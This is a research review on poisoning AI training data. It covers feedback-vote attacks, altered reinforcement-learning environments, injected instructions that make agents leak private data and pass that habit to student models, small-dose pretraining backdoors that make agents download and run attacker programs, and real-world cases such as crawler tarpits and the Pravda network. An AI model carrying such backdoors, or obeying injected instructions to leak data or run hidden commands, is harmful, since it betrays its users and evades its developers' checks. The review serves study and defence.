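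A user who can only chat with a model and vote on its answers seems to have little power, since the model writes the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with only that access. Much earlier research assumed an attacker with more access to the training process, and *LLM Hypnosis* includes Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) in that group.

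This attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true sentence and a false one, and gives a thumbs up when it produces the false one. The random choice matters because the attacker can't upvote a sentence the model never produces, and upvoting would change little if the model already produced it every time. GPT-5 produced the false sentence in 43% of trials and Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, in about 47%, which is often enough to give the attacker outputs to upvote.

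For the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues simulated a provider's feedback log with 2,000 entries, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary preferences. They trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on this log with KTO. One set of poisoned votes supported the existence of an invented African animal called a wag. After training, the model chose the false answer to multiple-choice questions about wags 51% of the time, up from 5%, or 65% if the attacker had also included the question "What is a Wag?" in the prompts. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

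The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At this dose it went back to its original answers about wags and financial news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code. After the attacker had voted for programs that skip a standard security check on web connections, the model left out the check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it contradict what it knows. If so, an attacker who works through feedback is more likely to succeed in reinforcing bad habits than in teaching the model invented facts.

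They also tried DPO, which trains on pairs of answers. They describe its effects as comparable, but their figures, 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers, look considerably smaller. They did not test a commercial service, which might filter votes or limit how many come from one account. A single attacker might also struggle to supply a tenth of a large provider's feedback, although with the financial news, 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a 73% rate in multiple choice.

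A log of this attack would be accurate, because the user did type the prompt, the model wrote the answer, and the user pressed the button.

### Reinforcement learning in an altered environment

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some state, which describes its situation, and it picks an action. The environment then moves it to a new state, according to rules called transitions, and gives it a reward. The program gradually works out a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that gets as much reward as possible.

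*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) compares poisoning a reinforcement learning agent's environment to hiding a second piece of cheese in a maze while a mouse is learning its way around. After the attacker removes the extra cheese, the mouse still looks for it.

An example adapted from *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) shows how this works. In the paper, the attacker edits the rewards in a stored log. Here the environment itself behaves differently, and nobody edits the log. A robot works in two rooms, A and B. At each step it can stay or move to the other room. It earns 1 point for each step it begins in room A and nothing for steps it begins in B. The attacker wants it to move at every step.

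| Room and action | Unaltered | Altered reward | Altered transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 1 point, ends in A | **0.4 points**, ends in A | 1 point, **ends in B** |
| A, move | 1 point, ends in B | 1 point, ends in B | 1 point, **ends in A** |
| B, stay | 0 points, ends in B | 0 points, ends in B | 0 points, ends in B |
| B, move | 0 points, ends in A | 0 points, ends in A | 0 points, ends in A |
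| Best policy | Stay in A, leave B | Always move | Always move |

In the unaltered environment, the robot does best by going to room A and staying there, which earns an average of 1 point per step. If it always moved, it would alternate between the rooms and earn 0.5. With the altered reward, staying in A earns only 0.4, so always moving becomes the best policy. With the altered transitions, the two actions swap their effects in room A, so the robot has to choose "move" to stay there. In both cases, an honest learner correctly finds the best policy for the environment it experiences. When it later works in the unaltered rooms, it keeps moving and earns half what it could.

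Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, worked out when such attacks are possible in general. Write ρ(π, M) for the average reward of policy π in environment M. The attacker looks for an altered environment M′, as close as possible to the original, in which the target policy π† beats every other policy π by some margin ε:

ρ(π†, M′) ≥ ρ(π, M′) + ε

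In the altered-reward column of the table, the margin is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that an attacker who can change the rewards can always satisfy this condition. Changing only the transitions is sometimes not enough. For example, if every action in every state gives about the same reward, changing where the actions lead makes little difference. In their four-state simulation, reward attacks worked for every margin they tried, up to 1, while transition attacks became impossible above 0.85. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020), a longer version of the work, covers an attacker who can change both.

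An attacker can change an environment's transitions without owning the environment. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of a program that manages a warehouse's stock. The state changes with supply and demand, so anyone who can place enough fake orders can change the transitions.

Better learning algorithms do not protect against this. The standard measure of a learner's efficiency is its regret, the reward it loses by not following the best policy from the start. Rakhsha and colleagues show that the lower a learner's regret, the lower the upper limit on the expected number of steps on which it departs from the attacker's policy. An efficient learner therefore tends to adopt that policy sooner. *SleeperNets* (2024) proves something similar for backdoors in reinforcement learning. In the altered environments it studies, an optimal policy always takes the attacker's action when the trigger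 is present, while in ordinary states the optimal policies are the same as in the original environment. So a learner that reaches an optimal policy has the backdoor but otherwise behaves normally.

The attack can also become harder to see over time. In the altered-reward example, the attacker interferes only when the robot stays in room A. Once the robot has learned to avoid doing that, the attacker rarely interferes, and nearly all new log entries are what the unaltered environment would have produced. Rakhsha and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a well-known learning algorithm. The learner settled on the policy the attacker wanted, and the average size of the attacker's changes per step shrank toward zero.

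These results assume that the attacker knows all the original rewards and transitions, and the simulations use small environments with simple choices. The results show what an agent can learn from an altered environment, but they reveal little about how much a real attacker could alter.

### When one agent's records train another

An injected command can have a lasting effect if one agent obeys it and a second agent then trains on the record of what the first did. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. The first agent, the "teacher", is a powerful model, and the second, the "student", is a cheaper model that learns to imitate it.

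The attacker controls only a web page, tool or other source that the teacher visits, and adds a trigger t and an injected instruction j to that source's ordinary content o. The record then pairs what the teacher saw, (o, t, j), with the attacker's action, a†.

In the experiments, the attack was to send private information to an outside server. In the shopping test, the malicious instruction came from a tool that appeared to log actions for compliance. In the web test, the instruction was in a hidden part of the page.

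| | Shopping tasks (τ-Bench) | Web tasks (WebArena) |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4,000 | About 54,000 |
| Of which poisoned | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Student model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Leaked information, before and after training | 17%, then 100% | 41%, then 92% |
| Completed the task, before and after training | 23%, then 44% | 0.6%, then 16% |

The student became much better at its job while it was learning to leak data, so a developer who looked only at task completion would have thought the training set was good. The poisoned web records had also passed two automatic quality checks. One language model described each record's apparent goal, and another kept only the records that made sense as attempts to reach that goal.

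At test time, Boisvert and colleagues showed the student the same injected instruction that had fooled the teacher. The result is therefore less striking than a backdoor with a harmless-looking trigger, because the student is partly just following an instruction. The leak rates before training are meant to separate this effect from the effect of training, and they suggest that training made the student far more likely to obey. But training on clean records might also have raised the leak rate somewhat, by making the student better at using tools and following instructions, so a student trained only on clean records would be a better comparison.

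Screening the records for attacks only partly helped. The best of four detection models, AprielGuard, flagged 69% of the poisoned web records and no clean ones, but it caught only about 10% of the poisoned shopping records. Even in the web data, it would have missed more than 370 poisoned records, and 225 poisoned records were enough to have some effect in a separate experiment.

More training on clean tasks did not remove the behaviour either. Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor directly in a student model's training data, then trained the resulting model with reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. Its task completion rose from about 35% to 45%, but it still leaked information in 99.6% of tests with the trigger. The clean tasks never contained the trigger, and the reward depended only on whether the model finished the task, so nothing in the training discouraged the leak.

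The researchers chose how often the teacher met poisoned content. They did not estimate how often a real attacker could get a teacher to visit a page or use a tool. That rate is the equivalent of the inclusion probability that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments. Developers who choose the websites and tools themselves may be much less exposed than those who let the teacher choose.

### Why there may be no clean copy

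Behavioural data often have no earlier good version, whereas a hijacked image or a vandalised article had one before the attack, and somebody may have kept it. The attacker's vote did not exist until the attacker cast it, and the worm already contained its junk strings when it arrived. The compliance tool replied to one agent about one order at one moment, and possibly nobody else has ever asked it the same thing.

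For an agent, the collector records a sequence in which each reward r and each new state s depends on what the agent has just done:

D = (s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …)

If an attacker has altered the environment, checking D requires comparing it with the responses the unaltered environment would have given to the same actions. A developer can do this for a simulated shop run from a saved image by starting a fresh copy, repeating the actions and comparing the responses, as long as the saved image is clean and any random events can be reproduced. A developer can't restart a live website this way, and repeating a request may not reveal the attack, because the attacker may have since removed the malicious content or may show it only to visitors that look like agents.

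A developer also can't determine whether the environment was altered by replaying the log. Replaying it can show that a training program turns these entries into this policy, but the replay uses the rewards and states that the altered environment supplied. In the two-room example, a log from the altered-reward environment contains the entry "A, stay, 0.4, A". Every replay will use a reward of 0.4, and nothing in the entry indicates that it should have been 1.

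Statistical methods have the same limitation. Off-policy evaluation uses a log produced by one policy to estimate how well another would perform. From the robot's log, it would estimate that the robot would have earned 0.4 points per step by staying in room A, which is correct for the altered environment but wrong for the real one. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (2024) treats these estimates themselves as targets for poisoning.

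A different answer would also have changed the later steps. If the compliance tool had returned an ordinary confirmation, the teacher would have continued with the customer's order, through pages and actions that are not in the log. Finding out what would have happened requires a working copy of the honest environment, or a record detailed enough to rebuild one. Even this is impossible for votes, because an attacker who is asked to vote again can give the same answer.

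## How much poison does a model need?

An attacker who works through hostile sources usually controls very little of a model's training data, perhaps a few hundred comments or a handful of encyclopedia articles among trillions of words. Whether this is enough depends on how the amount of poison needed grows with the dataset. If poison has to make up a fixed share of the data, the attacker must plant more of it as datasets grow, but if a fixed number of documents is enough, larger datasets offer no protection and give the attacker more places to put those documents.

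Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers then turn the model into a chatbot by training it on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% of which were poison.

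The researchers tested four attacks. Three used a trigger to make the model either produce gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour one product over another or get a factual comparison wrong. After clean post-training, every attack except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect. The gibberish attack persisted when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned.

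Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a model's training data. They multiplied the estimated 6.5% of English Wikipedia that is open to well-timed edits by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of their training data, which gives about 0.27%. The argument doesn't hold for the more recent Dolma 3, where the same edits would reach only about 0.004% of documents because Wikipedia supplies just 0.067% of them.

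In a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues also measured the poison as a share of the training data. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same.

A developer can't predict from either result what would happen with a dataset ten times larger. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million tokens of poison, and the experiment could not separate the effect of the poison's share of the data from the effect of its amount.

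### The same 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the data by keeping the number fixed while the clean data grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset and ran each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

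Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers tested whether the trigger made a model produce gibberish by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without it. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

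With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this made no visible difference to the attack.

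The two ways of measuring poison lead to very different forecasts for larger models. The table starts from the smallest model and assumes 20 tokens per parameter throughout. The last row is hypothetical, since Souly and colleagues tested no model with more than 13 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed if the count is constant | Documents needed if the share is constant |
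|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 250 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 250 | About 5,400 |
| 500 billion | 10 trillion | 250 | About 208,000 |

A likely reason clean data do so little to dilute the poison is that they never contain the trigger. A model learns nothing from a million ordinary documents about what should follow that phrase. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset some of the dilution.

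Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chatbots (trained finished models further) on requests to name a bird. In 600 poisoned examples, the request came from "Michael" and the answer was an obsolete 19th-century name. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to unrelated questions from Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, in which other people asked and got current bird names, the figure rose to 71.9%. The model seems to have learned from the clean examples that the user's name mattered. In a dataset of fixed size, the effect was strongest at intermediate shares of poison and almost disappeared when every example was poisoned. Nobody could poison such large shares of the open web, but the results show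 that the share of poisoned data can be a misleading measure of danger.

### Other behaviours and later stages of training

Souly and colleagues also tried a subtler attack than gibberish, making a model switch from English to German after a trigger. They continued pretraining a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with between 0.1% and 5% poison. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more of them when many were packed into the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each update. The researchers suspect that a model has to go through a certain number of updates that include poison. Poison scattered thinly across the web would easily meet that condition.

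The same pattern held in fine-tuning. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, learned to comply with harmful requests only when they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly affected how many poisoned examples the attack needed. In another experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch to German through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

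"Near-constant" leaves room for slight growth. For the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, Souly and colleagues fitted this formula, where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

As β grows, the exponent shrinks toward zero and the success rate approaches 100%. According to the formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples requires only about five more poisoned ones. The formula is a better guide to the trend than to actual numbers, because it predicts 80% success at 30-odd poisoned examples, while the experiments required 50 to 90. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well. The one they fitted to the Pythia results does not contain n.

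The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how the developer trains the model. When the researchers varied the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, the number needed for 80% success on GPT-3.5-turbo ranged from 20 to 90. An attacker who posts text on the web does not know the learning rate. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of training, even though it held across model sizes.

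A share is still the better measure for an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned and clean models on ordinary text. Let Δ be the relative increase in perplexity and ε the poisoned share of the training tokens. Their results roughly follow a power law:

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

If the attacker has N tokens of poison in a dataset of D tokens, then ε = N/D, so adding clean data reduces the damage. In the simplest case the exponent a is 2, and ten times as much clean data would cut the damage a hundredfold. Halder and colleagues found non-integer exponents, and both C and a changed with model size and length of training, so the law can't easily be used to forecast damage in much larger models. The contrast with backdoors makes sense because here every clean document contains evidence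 against the poison.

### Does the backdoor survive post-training?

Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They tested simple behaviours, mostly right after the poisoning, whereas a real chatbot goes through post-training before anyone uses it. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

The researchers' follow-up tests give some reassurance. Continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. When they fine-tuned Llama on all the poison first and a large amount of clean data afterwards, the backdoor almost vanished. They also imitated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and the same approach brought it close to zero on Pythia. These examples targeted the specific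 behaviour the attacker had planted. Real safety training also targets harmful answers directly, but it may miss a behaviour that nobody thought to train against.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built complete agents that type commands on a computer. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then put them through three stages of clean post-training. The poison was designed to make the agents download and run a program from the attacker's server when they saw a trigger. Some of it was sample conversations in which an assistant did this. The rest was ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change, that stated the link between the trigger and the command as fact.

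The prose worked much better than the sample conversations. At a share of 0.1%, with a particular kind of file path as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts after training on prose, compared with 3.2% after training on conversations. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted one bad command as a success, reasoning that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times. The smaller models reached 51.9% and 13.1%. With an odd string of punctuation as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%.

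In these experiments, 0.1% means about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, and with 50,000 it did so on 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the higher rate with fewer documents is probably noise. The 2,500 short documents held about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments, but had little effect. This suggests that an agent backdoor that has to survive post-training needs much more poison than a gibberish backdoor does. However, the low-dose runs used only the weaker trigger, so they don't show how few documents the file-path version would need. All three models were also trained on the same amount of data, so this experiment, like Zhang and colleagues' work, can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data mattered.

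### Changing what a model prefers

Poisoning a model without a trigger is harder. To make a model prefer one company to another, the poison has to change its answers to ordinary questions, and both the other web text in the training data and the developer's post-training may counteract that change.

Graf and colleagues tested this with text in the style of the web comments they had studied. They chose three pairs of rival companies: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring the first company, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters at three poison rates, then applied instruction tuning, a form of post-training that uses examples of good answers to requests. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring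 the first company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

A clean model favoured the attacker's company between 51% and 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that rate.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
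| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after tuning and the largest about 14%. At the lowest rate, the figures were about 60% and 21%. The results for the larger models are noisy, since the 709-million-parameter model kept less of the effect at 0.1% poison than at 0.01%. All these figures come from poison formatted as a chat, with "User" and "Assistant" labels that a filter could easily spot. Poison without the labels, which is closer to a real comment, still moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 18.2 points before tuning, but tuning removed the whole effect.

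Graf and colleagues trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same poisoning rate a larger model received more poison. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were both trained on roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences moved by 9.5 and 11.1 points before tuning. With ten times as much poison, they moved by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The larger model had 11 times as much clean data in each comparison, so here too the amount of poison predicts the effect better than its share of the data does. After tuning, the smaller model kept 5.5 points of the shift with the lower amount of poison and 7.4 with the higher, while the larger model kept 1.5 and 2.7. A roughly constant amount of poison seems to be enough to put a preference into these models, but the larger ones lose more of it in tuning.

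Other work suggests that larger models are not harder to poison. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences and false comparisons persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues found that backdoors survived better in larger models. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) used fine-tuning to shift models' attitudes to 30 public figures, with 10,000 examples for each. It succeeded for a greater proportion of the figures on a model with 27 billion parameters than on models with 12 or 4 billion, though fine-tuning introduces the poison much later in training than pretraining does. Backdoors may survive because clean post-training rarely includes the trigger. It does include plenty of ordinary questions, so this would not explain why Zhang and colleagues' planted preferences lasted. Their study used different post-training data and larger models, and nobody has yet varied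 these one at a time.

Implanting a false fact also seems to take more than 250 documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents of about 500 tokens each. It typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents for a model to adopt a false fact, and using more helped with implausible facts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts at once. Its belief rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. In both studies, the researchers trained the model directly on the documents, without mixing them into billions of others.

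### How many attempts would 250 documents take?

An attacker who needs n poisoned documents, and whose attempts each succeed with probability p, should expect to make n / p attempts. With 250 documents and the 0.13% that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, that gives:

n / p = 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

If a model needed a constant share of poison instead, an attacker would have to make about 160 million attempts to plant the 208,000 documents in the last row of the first table. An attacker with commenting software might manage the smaller number of attempts, but the larger number would require a huge campaign that website owners would probably notice.

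The calculation assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which leaves little to luck. An attacker who made 190,000 attempts would then have about an even chance of getting at least 250 documents through, and about 213,000 attempts would raise that to 95%. In practice, many attempts would probably fail together. Most could be blocked if a popular comment system updated its spam filter or a developer stripped comments from every page. The average number of documents that got through could then be 250 even if the likely outcomes were close to zero or far more than the attacker needed.

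It also assumes that the poison works as a comment, which no experiment has shown for the gibberish backdoor. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while Graf and colleagues' comments were fluent questions and answers of about 50 tokens. A moderator would be more likely to notice a comment made up of a strange phrase and a string of nonsense than a fluent one.

It is also unclear whether 50 tokens of poison have as much effect as 1,680. If the number of updates that include the trigger matters most, 250 short comments might be enough. If the total amount of poisoned text matters most, matching 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 comments and 6.5 million attempts.

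For a planted preference, the comments have at least been tested in roughly the right form. The 270,000 tokens that moved the 709-million-parameter model by 11 points correspond to about 5,400 comments, which would take more than 4 million attempts. Instruction tuning then reduced the effect to 1.5 points.

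## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

People have put hostile material on the web for AI crawlers to find, and some of it has reached public crawls and at least one published training set. But no production model is publicly known to have changed its behaviour because of such material.

A real case of poisoning involves four steps: somebody publishes hostile content, a crawler saves it, the saved copy gets through curation into a training set, and a model trained on that set behaves differently. The evidence may cover only some of these steps, and proof that one happened is weak evidence that the next did. Graf and colleagues, for example, estimated that only about 4% of comments planted on web pages would end up in a training set.

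| Case | Published | Saved by a crawl | In a training set | Changed a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes, software that traps crawlers among generated pages | Yes | Yes | One page found | Nobody has tested |
| Poison Fountain, a service that supplies faulty text and code | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Nobody has tested |
| Nightshade, a tool that alters artists' images | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Only in experiments |
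| Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Nobody has tested |
| An article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly | A model can recite it |
| Lapsed domains bought to poison image datasets | None found | None found | None found | None found |

### Mazes and faulty code

*Anti-AI in the Wild* provides the most detailed evidence, tracing the output of several anti-AI tools from the websites that serve it to a finished training set.

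Two of the tools are crawler tarpits, which serve unwanted crawlers an endless supply of generated pages that link to one another. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, writes its pages with a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on which words tended to follow the previous ones in a sample text. The result reads normally for a few words at a time but makes no sense overall. Iocaine's pages contain little more than strings of words, titles and links. Both tools mainly waste the crawler's time. When the researchers sent a crawler into their own copy of Iocaine, each request turned up more than four new addresses on average, and 5,053 remained unvisited when they stopped it after 1,500 requests. On a control site made of ordinary text, the crawler ran out of pages after 395.

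Poison Fountain, which appeared in December 2025, is meant to damage models trained on its output. Website owners set up their servers to forward crawlers' requests to its feed, which generates a new document each time, usually computer code or something resembling technical documentation. The researchers collected 2,000 of these documents in August 2026. Three members of the team checked a sample of 322 by hand for nonexistent functions, misused functions, false facts and broken logic. One program, for example, wrote an empty value exactly when it had something to write. The team found at least one such error in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the text samples.

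The researchers gathered 173 candidate web addresses, mostly from Reddit discussions, to find out whether crawlers had saved any such material. They narrowed these to eight sites that people had publicly identified as serving generated content, looked each one up in Common Crawl's index and read the saved pages. The six crawls from January to June 2026 held 564 distinct documents from three of the sites: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a tarpit a blogger had built, and 14 from Poison Fountain. The researchers excluded another 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer because no Reddit post had disclosed those sites.

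All three sites in the count belong to the tools' developers. The only independent Poison Fountain site among the eight did not appear in Common Crawl, so the count is a poor guide to how many ordinary website owners use the service. The real number could be much higher, since owners who use it have no particular reason to say so on Reddit. Searching for the text doesn't help either, because every response is new, and each defect the researchers confirmed occurred only once in the 2,000 documents.

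This lack of repetition probably also limits the harm. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments all paired the same trigger with the same response, whereas Poison Fountain's documents contain thousands of unrelated mistakes. Those mistakes may act more like random noise, which large models tolerate fairly well. This is a guess, because the researchers trained no models on the documents.

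### One page among 443 million

The researchers also ran the tools' output through published curation pipelines. The pipeline for StarCoder2, an open code-writing model, checks the form of code but not whether it works. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of real source code from GitHub.

StarCoder2's developers take their code from public repositories, not from web crawls, so the 93.6% is easy to misread. A Poison Fountain program would reach their pipeline only if somebody first uploaded it to a repository. A tool called Slopinator automates such uploads, but the researchers did not measure how much code it has added.

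Text survived filtering less consistently. The pipelines behind three large collections of web text, DCLM, FineWeb and C4, kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text, respectively. They kept between 3.0% and 6.1% of the Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had saved. FineWeb's filters kept 69.1% of the saved pages from the blogger's homemade tarpit. Page format seems to explain much of that higher rate. When the researchers rebuilt the tarpit's pages and removed the full stops at the ends of paragraphs, the share that passed FineWeb's filters fell from 91.9% to 16.4%.

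The researchers also found tarpit text in FineWeb, a finished training set. FineWeb contains pages crawled up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so they could look only for Nepenthes. Common Crawl had saved 53 Nepenthes pages in four crawls during 2025. The researchers searched all of the more than 443 million documents that FineWeb had kept from two of those crawls and found one Nepenthes page. The page describes the Red Sox playing against the Dutch, and its timestamp matches Common Crawl's record to the second.

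One page is about what the survival rate predicts. The two crawls held 36 of the 53 saved pages, and FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of such pages when the researchers tested them:

36 × 0.03 ≈ 1.1

A single page of nonsense won't noticeably affect a model, but this one got from a tarpit into a dataset that anyone can download and train on, and every organisation along the way was doing its normal work.

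### Altered pictures

Artists use two better-known tools, Glaze (2023) and Nightshade (2024), which alter a picture in ways people can hardly see. Glaze is meant to stop image generators from learning an artist's style. Nightshade is meant to corrupt what a generator learns about a subject, so that it draws the wrong thing when a user asks for it. According to the review of earlier research in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, fewer than 100 poisoned images can corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days.

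Downloads show that many people wanted to use the tool, but nobody appears to have counted altered pictures in a real training set or traced a fault in a commercial image generator to them. The protection may also be short-lived, as the same review cites studies in which it weakened once developers adapted their training or simply enlarged the images first. Developers can return to saved copies of a picture whenever a better cleaning method becomes available, and the artist can't update those copies.

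Users of these tools also have doubts. The researchers examined 252 Reddit threads about Nightshade and found scepticism in 77% of them and claims that it works in 64%, with many threads containing both. In communities that support AI or debate it, 31 posts mentioned removing the protection, getting around it or training on protected pictures, and 14 of those reported a removal tool, removal code or a training test in which the protection failed.

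### Do chatbots repeat Pravda from training or from search?

The most widely reported case is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin sites on about 150 domains that published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) describes an audit in which NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of their answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and were inconclusive in the rest.

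Sadeghi and Blachez refer to "retrieved data", which normally means pages that a chatbot finds by searching the web while it prepares an answer. An operator can stop the chatbot from using those pages by blocking the site, but blocking would not remove a claim that the model had learned in training. Some of the press still took their findings as proof of poisoned training. Meduza (2025), an independent Russian news site, ran the story under a headline about flooded training data.

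How quickly chatbots repeat a false claim can help show whether they learned it in training or found it by searching. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who posted an article about an invented hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Developers don't train and release new models overnight, so the chatbots almost certainly found the article by searching, although Schneier's title refers to training data. Search probably also explains a case in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), in which DuckDuckGo's AI search summary reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

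NewsGuard's audit contains a similar clue. According to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to a Pravda story, and a model is unlikely to produce the address of a recent article from memory. Roughly 100 other answers repeated a false claim without such a link, and these could have come from training, from search or from other websites carrying the same story.

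Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute that the network is manipulating chatbots. In their own small test, only 8% of answers referred to Pravda sites, mostly to debunk them, as they explain in an article quoted by Pulse Z. The references were concentrated in answers to questions that mainstream outlets had barely covered. They call such gaps data voids and argue that chatbots cite Pravda there because they can find little else.

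The 8% that Alyukov and colleagues found is closer to NewsGuard's 33% than it looks. They counted references to particular websites, while NewsGuard counted answers that repeated a false claim. The nearest equivalent in NewsGuard's audit is the 56 answers with direct links, or about 12%.

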